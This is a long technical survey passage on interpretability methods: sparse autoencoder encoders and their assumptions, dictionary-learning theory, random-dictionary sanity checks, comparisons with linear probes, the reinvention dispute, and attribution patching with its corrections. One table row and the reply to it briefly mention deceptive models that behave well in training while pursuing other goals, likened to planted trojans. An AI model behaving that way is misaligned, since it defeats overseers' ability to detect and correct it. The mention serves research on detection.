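For a ReLU encoder, $\mathcal S$ contains every list without negative numbers. We can choose each entry separately, and the nearest non-negative number to $v_i$ is $\max(v_i,0)$, so $(2,1,-1)$ becomes $(2,1,0)$. For TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, $\mathcal S$ contains the non-negative lists with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Keeping a positive entry removes $v_i^2$ from the squared distance, so the nearest list keeps the largest ones. With $k=1$, the same list becomes $(2,0,0)$. JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It fits less neatly because it equals a ReLU plus a term that involves a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

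So far this is a reformulation, but it becomes informative when we ask which activations switch a unit on. A ReLU unit is on wherever $w\cdot x+b>0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If a layer represents "small", "medium" and "large" as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, any ReLU unit that is on for "medium" is also on for "small" or "large".

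TopK units compete, so the region where one unit wins depends on the others and can have a more flexible shape. But TopK gives every input the same number of active units, even though a concept that varies in 100 dimensions needs more of them than one that varies in five. Hindupur and colleagues concluded that ReLU and JumpReLU assume linearly separable concepts, while TopK assumes concepts that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions. (The condition on angles applies strictly only to units without biases of their own. With $k=1$ and the entries $2$, $x+½$ and $2x-2$, TopK gives each of the three sizes its own unit.)

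They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane. They scored units by F1, which is 1 when a unit is active for all of a concept's examples and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both. For the second assumption, they used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. They designed the data to violate each encoder's assumption, so the tests were almost certain to confirm the predictions.

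From the same reasoning, Hindupur and colleagues designed a new encoder, SpaDE. Each unit has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and

$$v_i=-\lambda\|x-w_i\|_2^2.$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Projecting onto it turns $(-1,-2,-4)$ into $(1,0,0)$ and $(-0.2,-0.4,-2)$ into $(0.6,0.4,0)$, so the number of active units can vary. A prototype at 2 would isolate "medium". On the clusters in the plane, SpaDE's best units scored 1 for both concepts.

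Evidence from trained networks is more informative. Hindupur and colleagues trained 200-unit autoencoders on the image model DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs. The ReLU and JumpReLU scores varied between classes, which fits the idea that some classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary. SpaDE had the highest-scoring units for every class, with perfect scores for a few, including gas pumps and French horns.

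This supports the claim that different encoders find different concepts, but is weaker evidence that SpaDE is better in general. SpaDE resembles clustering because it assigns each input to nearby prototypes, and each photograph in this test belongs to exactly one class. In the earlier example of eyes and mouths, clustering failed because one image contained both. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts.

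### Autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the state of a layer. A transcoder describes a computation, because it reads the input of one of the model's MLP layers and predicts that layer's output through a sparse code. A crosscoder reads activations from several sources, such as different layers, and rebuilds all of them from one shared code. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave all three the same definition:

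$$c=\sigma(W_Ex_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat x_{\text{out}}=W_Dc,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|x_{\text{out}}-\hat x_{\text{out}}\|_2^2.$$

For an SAE, $x_{\text{out}}=x_{\text{in}}$. For a transcoder, $x_{\text{in}}$ is an MLP's input and $x_{\text{out}}$ is its output. For a crosscoder, both are the joined activations of all its sources. The function $\sigma$ must leave each entry unchanged or set it to zero, as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK do.

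Tang and colleagues assumed that activations really are sparse sums of fixed feature directions. They then approximated the loss by considering each of the $n$ features on its own:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}=\sum_{d=1}^n M_d\,\|r_d-W_D\,\sigma(W_Ep_d)\|_2^2,$$

where $p_d$ and $r_d$ are feature $d$'s directions in the input and output, and $M_d$ reflects how often and how strongly the feature appears alone.

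They proved that this loss is piecewise biconvex. "Biconvex" means that if we fix either the encoder or the decoder, the loss is a convex function of the other, so every local minimum is a global minimum. With one feature and one unit, for example, the loss is $(1-de)^2$, where $e$ is the encoder weight and $d$ the decoder weight. If we fix $e$, this is a parabola in $d$. But the loss is not convex in both together, because it is zero at $(e,d)=(2,½)$ and at $(½,2)$ but about 0.32 halfway between them. "Piecewise" means that this holds only as long as the same units are on for the same features.

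Training can therefore stall where neither layer can improve alone. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two units, only one of which may be on at a time. Unit 1 is on for both features and outputs $(½,½)$, while unit 2 is never on. Each feature has a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1. With this encoder, the decoder can't do better than the average, $(½,½)$, and with this decoder, the encoder can't do better either. Giving each feature its own unit would reduce the loss to zero, but both layers would have to change.

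This explains how overloaded units can coexist with dead ones, which never activate. It also explains why restarting dead units during training helps, a technique Bricken and colleagues had already used. Tang and colleagues confirmed on activations from Llama 3.1 8B that restarting lowered the final loss. They proved that such points exist for a wide range of patterns, but the proof does not establish how often training ends at one.

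A loss of zero doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose that unit A responds equally to both features and writes $(0,1)$, while unit B responds only to the first and writes $(1,-1)$. Together they rebuild each feature exactly when it appears alone, even though A responds to both. A penalty on the size of the code would count against this solution, because the first feature activates two units instead of one.

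The theory also covers feature absorption, such as when a "dog" unit stays off for border collies because another unit responds to them instead. Tang and colleagues prove that if a set of units for broad concepts is possible, so is one in which a narrower concept has split off in this way. The theorem shows that absorption is possible, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Every border collie is a dog, so one unit that writes both the "dog" and "border collie" directions incurs a smaller penalty than two units.

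The approximation seriously limits all these results. Its error is at most $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest possible reconstruction error and each feature is absent with probability at least $S$. If one feature is active on average, so that $n(1-S)=1$, the bound is $C$, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed $C$ anyway. The theory is therefore guaranteed to be accurate only when features are rarely active together, but the main difficulty in dictionary learning is separating features that often are. In Tang and colleagues' own benchmark, 1,000 features are each active about 1% of the time, so about ten are active at once and the bound is $100C$.

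Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that keeps some units close to known feature directions. On the benchmark, they counted each remaining feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the feature's true direction.

| Method | Features recovered | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Transcoder | 23.60% | 25.05% |
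| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% |
| ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs | 0% | 0% |

(BatchTopK applies one limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active units than others.) The gains are small. On image embeddings from the model CLIP, 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to about 24%, but in that test the average embedding of each image class served as both an anchor and the "true" feature. A unit anchored to one breed of dog may also lie close to the averages of other breeds, which would raise the score without the autoencoder discovering anything. Anchoring also requires knowing some of the features beforehand, and people use SAEs largely to avoid that.

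### TopK moves to cross-layer transcoders

Having a common structure makes it easier to reuse a technique. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}\,a^{l'},$$

where $a^{l'}$ is the code at layer $l'$. Researchers use CLTs to trace circuits through a model. The standard recipe used JumpReLU, with a penalty that controls sparsity only indirectly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, brought over TopK from autoencoders. They also pooled the units of all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, so that the training process could decide how many to use in each layer.

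| Version | Active units per token | Variance unexplained | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement came from switching to TopK. Pooling added about half a percentage point, although it helped more in the middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct. Layer 16 received 14.4 active units on average and the last layer only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues also found that better reconstruction led to more complete circuits, and that combining a fixed number of active units with sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times faster. This useful transfer between methods relied only on their shared layout, not on any theorem about biconvexity.

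### Whether a second run finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. By November 2026 this problem was so familiar that the field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave it its own heading, alongside dead, duplicated and absorbed features.

Classical theory gives reasons to expect it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They proved that nearly identical dictionaries don't guarantee nearly identical codes. In the earlier example with the dictionary vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the exact codes for $(2,2)$ included $(2,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2\sqrt2)$, so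 two encoders could share this dictionary and still assign different concepts to the same input.

The restricted isometry property, from the theory of compressed sensing, rules this out. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\|c\|^2\le\|Dc\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|c\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse list $c$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small. The difference between the two codes above is $(2,2,-2\sqrt2)$, which $D$ maps to zero, so the condition fails. Checking every combination of dictionary vectors would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. If it holds, reconstruction is nearly perfect and the features appear in varied enough combinations, they prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable.

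They used this theory to change TopK in three steps. First they allowed negative codes, so that a feature and its opposite need only one vector. Then they added a penalty based on the isometry condition. Finally they replaced the one-pass encoder with five repeated steps, an idea that Gregor and LeCun had published in 2010. These are the results for the language model Pythia-160M:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
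|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Plus isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Plus repeated encoding | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the share of features active in either run that were active in both. With TopK it was only about 40%. Negative codes raised it, but the isometry penalty lowered it again. However, the penalty raised the overlap from 39.8% to 47.2% when a classical search algorithm, rather than the encoder, computed the codes, and it helped slightly on DINOv2. The repeated encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least stable features. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training it.

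On artificial data with independent features, by contrast, the full version was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of 0.997 against 0.113 for TopK. Part of that gap came from the design of the data, because the true codes included negative numbers, which TopK can't produce. The theory explains why instability is possible, but its recommendations had mixed success in real models, where reconstruction is far from perfect.

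### Going back to sparse coding

Several groups have replaced the one-pass encoder with older algorithms or added older constraints. One such algorithm, matching pursuit (1993), chooses dictionary vectors one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. With the three vectors above and the activations $(2,1)$, it first picks $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which explains $(1.5,1.5)$. It then picks $(1,0)$ as the best match to the remainder, $(0.5,-0.5)$. One such constraint, used in the archetypal dictionary, requires each vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues found in 2025 that this makes the dictionary more consistent between runs.

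Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, went furthest and removed the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best code for each input separately:

$$\min_{c\ge0}\ ½\|x-Dc-b\|_2^2+\lambda\|c\|_1.$$

It then updates the dictionary and repeats. The penalty makes codes too small. For example, if one feature's value should be 2 and $\lambda=0.5$, the minimum is at 1.5. ConSDL therefore keeps the chosen features but refits their values without the penalty. It also discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

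Before building ConSDL, Choi and colleagues measured how much the encoder reduces the accuracy of an SAE's codes. They trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, then kept each dictionary fixed and searched for better codes. For a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 features, the correlation between the recovered and true codes rose from 0.833 to 0.975. Better codes hardly helped when the dictionary was bad, which suggested using the search throughout training. ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including ones with up to 12,288 features where the other methods failed.

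They then compared it with six SAEs on two vision models and two small language models. Its matched dictionary vectors from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their codes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the SAE average, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE on each measure. The matching-pursuit SAE had similarly stable dictionaries but much less stable codes.

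On Pythia-160M, plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 features dead. Refitting the values revived them all but left 3,191 duplicates, which the penalty on similar features eliminated. Statisticians already knew that the sparsity penalty shrinks codes, so Choi and colleagues could draw on existing remedies for the dead features.

This is the best evidence so far that the dictionary-learning view was more than relabelling. The view pointed to a specific fault in SAEs, researchers measured the fault, and a method based on the older algorithms reduced it. But the method takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. They also have not ruled out Bricken and colleagues' worry that a powerful search finds features the language model cannot use.

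### Concepts that curve

All these methods assume that a concept is a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that instead form curved surfaces, or manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a loop, and colours form a bowl with hue running around it. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests the model uses this arrangement.

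A dictionary can capture such a shape with a few vectors that together span the space containing it, or tile it with many vectors that each respond to one part. Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 circles, spheres and other shapes. The SAEs captured shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the features were spread across unrelated shapes, and with more, many redundant features were active at once, which the researchers call dilution.

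They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and mostly found dilution, where explaining a concept's shape took far more features than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. Looking at one of these features alone would not show that the model represents time as a continuous quantity. The regions where features were active for days of the week also had the flat or angular boundaries that Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, though Fel and Lubana worked on both papers.

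Curvature may be another reason that dictionaries are unstable. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, three vectors spaced evenly around the plane can reconstruct all the days, and so can the same three vectors rotated by any angle. Two training runs may therefore learn different vectors without either being wrong. Curvature can't explain all of the instability, because ConSDL made dictionaries more consistent while still using straight directions, but it may explain some of the inconsistency that remains.

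Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics to find features that belong to one shape. The model estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. The method grouped the features for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. But features that respond to several things blur these groups. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until researchers can build tools that search for shapes directly.

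### What a random dictionary can do

Better dictionary learning has not clearly made the features more useful. When Choi and colleagues predicted concepts from one or five features, ConSDL was best in some settings and slightly behind in others. Nelson and colleagues' four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a similar test, despite large differences in stability. Either stability matters little for these tasks or the tests are too easy.

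*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. One version kept the dictionary vectors random and let only the encoder learn. Another kept the encoder's directions random. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the dictionary vectors move but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The tests used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Below, variance explained is for JumpReLU SAEs and the other figures are for BatchTopK SAEs, all from settings with 160 or more active features.

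| Version | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Random dictionary | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The random dictionary predicted concepts as well as the trained one. With tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. The editing test was to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The trained SAE was clearly better at this than the two random versions.

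The soft-frozen version came much closer, scoring 0.79 for variance explained and up to 0.78 for editing. Its features also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the soft-frozen SAE could learn a great deal. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any other direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results are stronger evidence against the concept-prediction test than against SAEs.

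Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They mixed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, as expected from classical theory. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar scores do not guarantee reproducible features. In one configuration, an SAE trained on a hundredth of the data scored 0.659 for interpretability, compared with 0.683 for one trained on all of it, and predicted concepts almost as accurately.

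Another control changes the language model instead of the SAE. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Such a transformer has learned nothing, so any meaning in its features must come from the text or the autoencoder. A high interpretability score therefore needs a comparison of this kind before it counts as evidence about the model. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on a model with shuffled weights.

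Some SAE features pass such a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used them to match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics, and compared them with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The researchers decided beforehand what result would make them withdraw their claim. The SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, while the random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. At least for matching, training gave the SAE information that random directions don't have.

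### Comparisons with simpler tools

If SAE features correspond to a model's own concepts, they should help people detect and change those concepts. For detection, the most natural alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on raw activations with labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, including under conditions that might have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average, probes that used SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the activations. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to other methods did not consistently improve results. Simple alternatives also matched SAEs at finding spurious correlations and bad data.

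Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. They had reason to hope that a probe built on meaningful concepts would generalise better to such prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

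*AxBench* (2025) tests methods for changing a model's behaviour by having the model follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Simple baselines again beat SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had not used the best features. When they used supervised data to help choose and label features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to poor selection or labelling rather than bad dictionaries. But their method needs labelled examples, which could also be used with a simpler tool.

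The choice of training run can also affect how well a dictionary steers a model, an instability that dictionary-learning theory helps to explain. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for steering a model of astronomical images. All of them beat a random direction of the same size, but only two beat the difference in means, which is the average activation with a property minus the average without it. Changing only the random seed moved the success rate by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction error did not predict which dictionary would work.

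agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the reaction to these results an overcorrection. Written by the team behind the probing comparison, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that more ambitious work on SAEs is still reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great.

Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest in *Position* that the results can be reconciled if SAEs are worse than other tools for acting on known concepts but especially good for discovering new ones. A linear probe can't discover concepts, because somebody has to supply the labels. The distinction fits the evidence, since detecting harmful intent and steering towards a named concept both start from a known concept. It would also lead us to expect successes like Bhalla and colleagues' discovery of features for scientific uncertainty. But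 discovery also needs a baseline, and a fair one would be the concepts that people find in the same activations with clustering or another simple method.

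## 2023–2026: The dispute over reinvention between research communities

Sparse autoencoders reached language models largely through researchers who had joined the field because they worried about AI safety. They called their work mechanistic interpretability and shared much of it on blogs and forums. In 2023 Stephen Casper, himself a safety researcher, warned this community against "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" what others had already done. If he was right, researchers could save a lot of effort by recognising when two literatures describe the same thing, which is a practical argument for unification.

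### Casper's examples

Casper had co-written an interpretability survey with 21 subsections. Only one covered circuits, the safety community's most popular topic, and only four drew a significant part of their content from that community. He had also heard its members advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

| Topic in the safety community | Older counterpart, according to Casper |
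|---|---|
| Polysemanticity (neurons that respond to unrelated things) and superposition | Entangled representations |
| Explaining a network as a program | Program synthesis and translation between programming languages |
| Contrast-consistent search, which trains a truth detector on pairs of true and false statements | Self-supervised contrastive probing |
| Detecting deceptive models, which behave well in training but pursue other goals | Detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model |
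| Softmax linear units, which make neurons in a layer compete | Lateral inhibition |

Casper gave most space to the first row. Deep learning researchers had written about entanglement since 2012, and Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors in 2016. He acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues had discussed earlier research more thoroughly than previous papers from the same circle, but feared that the new vocabulary had already cut off a generation of researchers from papers they needed.

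Several readers replied that he had overstated his case. One thought it far too strong to call the neglect of program synthesis "reinventing". Another argued that deception is a fuzzier category than trojans, because a deceptive model may not behave very differently when it meets a trigger. A third said that anyone can find an uncited predecessor to a paper with hindsight, and asked for an older paper on entanglement that made the same points with similar experiments.

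Others defended reinvention itself, arguing that people don't see everything that follows from what they know, so a new description can work as a shortcut, and that rediscovering a result also teaches someone how to discover things. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but not that it had been in these cases. A side discussion showed that such charges are hard to judge from citations alone. A reader suspected that the inventors of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, had overlooked related research by Geiger, Icard and Potts. One inventor replied that they knew this research well and had forgotten to cite it, but considered their own method importantly different.

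### A word with four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, traced the split between the communities through the history of the word "mechanistic". In its narrowest sense, the word describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. In a broader sense, it describes any research that inspects a model's internals. It can also refer to anything the safety-oriented community produces, or to interpretability as a whole. A study that merely correlates a neuron's activity with a topic is mechanistic in the broader sense but not the narrowest, and whether it counts in the third sense depends on who wrote it.

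Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which were then the main form of interpretability and were losing credibility. Machine learning was mostly image classification at the time, and studying circuits was new in computer vision. The project moved to language models in 2021, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already been studying neurons, attention and internal representations in those models for years, and had held a popular annual workshop since 2018.

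Newcomers to interpretability got some of its history wrong. One popular guide credited activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity on one input with its activity on another, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later took up gradient-based attribution, the approach Olah had wanted to get away from.

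Overlooking earlier warnings was more serious than failing to credit earlier work. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that probes could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found much the same problem with sparse autoencoders when they showed that a random dictionary predicts concepts as well as a trained one.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credited the study of induction heads with looking beyond single attention heads to how pairs of them interact, and the newer research community with making interpretability popular. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), members of that community defended themselves by arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models.

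### Is superposition just entanglement?

The reader who asked Casper for matching papers had the right idea, because a charge of renaming should survive a comparison of technical content. Researchers call a representation entangled when single units mix several underlying factors, such as an object's size and colour. Suppose two neurons represent the factors $a$ and $b$ as

$$n_1=a+b,\qquad n_2=a-b.$$

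Each neuron responds to both factors, so the representation is entangled and each neuron is polysemantic. The two words describe nearly the same thing. No information is lost, because a change of axes separates the factors completely, with $a=(n_1+n_2)/2$ and $b=(n_1-n_2)/2$.

Superposition is more specific. Suppose the two neurons represent three features, with directions 120° apart. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel. Both neurons' activations are then zero, just as they are when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues could therefore predict that networks would store more features as the features became sparser, which the first example gives no reason to expect.

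Casper was largely right about polysemanticity but wrong to treat superposition as the same idea. His better evidence was the 2016 research on word vectors, which used both the word "superposition" and the remedy, sparse coding, but did not include the experiments on when a network starts to use superposition.

### Attribution patching is gradient times distance

Activation patching compares two prompts, for example two sentences that differ in one name. To find out whether an attention head matters, researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace that head's activation $a$ with its activation $a'$ from the second. If $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right name, the effect is

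$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a).$$

This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda popularised, estimates the effect from the slope at $a$:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_aM(a).$$

Apart from a minus sign, this is gradient times distance, with the second prompt's activation as the baseline. It is also the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between components, a version called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores all the connections at once with two forward passes and one backward pass.

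The charge of renaming is fair here as far as the formula is concerned. *AtP* (2024), which refines the method, credits the estimate to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls EAP's formula "essentially identical" to that of a gradient-based input attribution method. But the application changed, because the formula was now used to score a model's internal parts, a task known as component attribution.

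The linear estimate's weaknesses carried over too. A single slope can miss a large effect if the model responds nonlinearly. Suppose a head gives a word an attention weight of 0.001 and the patch raises the underlying attention score by 10. The true weight rises to about 0.96, but the linear estimate is about 0.01. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) puts the score change needed to make a small weight $\alpha$ large at about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is roughly 7 here.

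### Integrated gradients for components

Attribution patching uses the same formula as gradient times distance, so it has the same known fault, and integrated gradients, the known repair, applies to it too. For example, if $M(a)=\min(a,1)$, patching $a$ from 2 to 0 changes $M$ by −1. The slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between the two values, ½, by the change in $a$, −2, which gives the correct effect of −1.

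*Have Faith in Faithfulness* used this parallel to develop EAP-IG. If $z$ and $z'$ are the word embeddings of the two prompts, the score of component $c$ in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is

$$(a'_c-a_c)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial M\big(z'+\tfrac km(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_c}.$$

The method blends the prompts in $m$ steps and reads the gradients for every component at each step, so the number of passes depends on $m$, not on the number of components. In November 2026, *Beyond Patching* still explained the benefit as avoiding flat spots in the gradient.

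The repair can make the scores worse at estimating the effect of a single patch. Suppose two components both fall from 1 to 0 and $M=ab$. Patching either one alone changes the output by −1, which plain attribution patching estimates exactly. EAP-IG gives each component −½, because the other component also shrinks as the prompts blend. The EAP-IG scores are complete, meaning they sum to the total change. Completeness is useful for dividing an effect among components, but here it keeps the scores from matching the effect of patching one component.

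*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, includes two versions of EAP-IG. One blends the prompts at the input, and the other blends activations separately at each layer. On a score for how well the selected circuit preserves the model's performance, blending at the input did better in nine of the eleven settings, tied in one and did worse in one. It also takes less computation.

### How much accuracy the correction adds

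Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error directly. They compared estimated and exact effects for the five components with the largest effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order Taylor term:

$$\hat\Delta+½\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,\qquad \delta=a'-a,$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. For $M=a^2$ and a swap from 1 to 2, the first-order estimate is 2, the correction adds 1, and the sum is exactly right. For larger swaps, they split the change into several steps.

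| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian, one step | Hessian, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

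Unlike EAP-IG, integrated gradients here uses ten steps along each component's own path. It removes about four fifths of the error on the first two rows. The corrected scores can also change which components researchers notice. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The Hessian correction moved it up to 12th.

The last two rows are puzzling. If $M$ is smooth, averaging the slope along a component's own path must converge to the exact effect as the steps get smaller, and the five-step Hessian method should too. Instead, both methods settle within half a point of each other and far from that effect, so curvature probably isn't the main cause of the remaining error. It seems more likely that the estimates and the exact swaps measure different things.

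Both refinements also take extra backward passes for every head, while an exact swap takes one forward pass per head, and a backward pass usually takes longer. Exact swaps are therefore faster as well as more accurate for scoring heads one at a time. The comparison is useful for diagnosing attribution patching, but EAP-IG is the more practical transfer because it scores everything together.

Two other papers from late 2026 found ways to reduce the error with less computation. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang observed that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2, and that the same components tended to be wrong across prompts. A few exact swaps can therefore show which estimates to correct. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that gradients taken halfway between the two activations came close to the true effect. For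 $M=a^3$ and a swap from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1. The halfway slope gives 0.75, while the average of the slopes at the two ends gives 1.5, which is twice as far off.

Researchers also applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to model components. Relevance patching (RelP), which appeared in 2025, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. Under LRP's basic rule, these coefficients equal the gradient in plain ReLU layers, so any gain has to come from other parts of a transformer, such as attention and normalisation. Zhang and Wang report that RelP finds more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their comparison because it scores parts of a different size.

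A method's purpose also affects these comparisons. GIM, another gradient method, was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in Zhang and Wang's tests. But its inventors designed it to find faithful circuits, not to estimate the effect of patching one head.

### SHAP on autoencoder features

Researchers can also apply attribution methods to sparse autoencoder features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times distance, then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful"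 over "awful" shifted.

For the linear probe, all three methods must give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_j$ is its average in a background sample. This is the old reduction for linear models. Xie and Al-Moubayed warned against treating the perfect agreement as a finding and used the reduction to check their code. This is a modest but real use for a unification, because a program that violates the identity has a bug.

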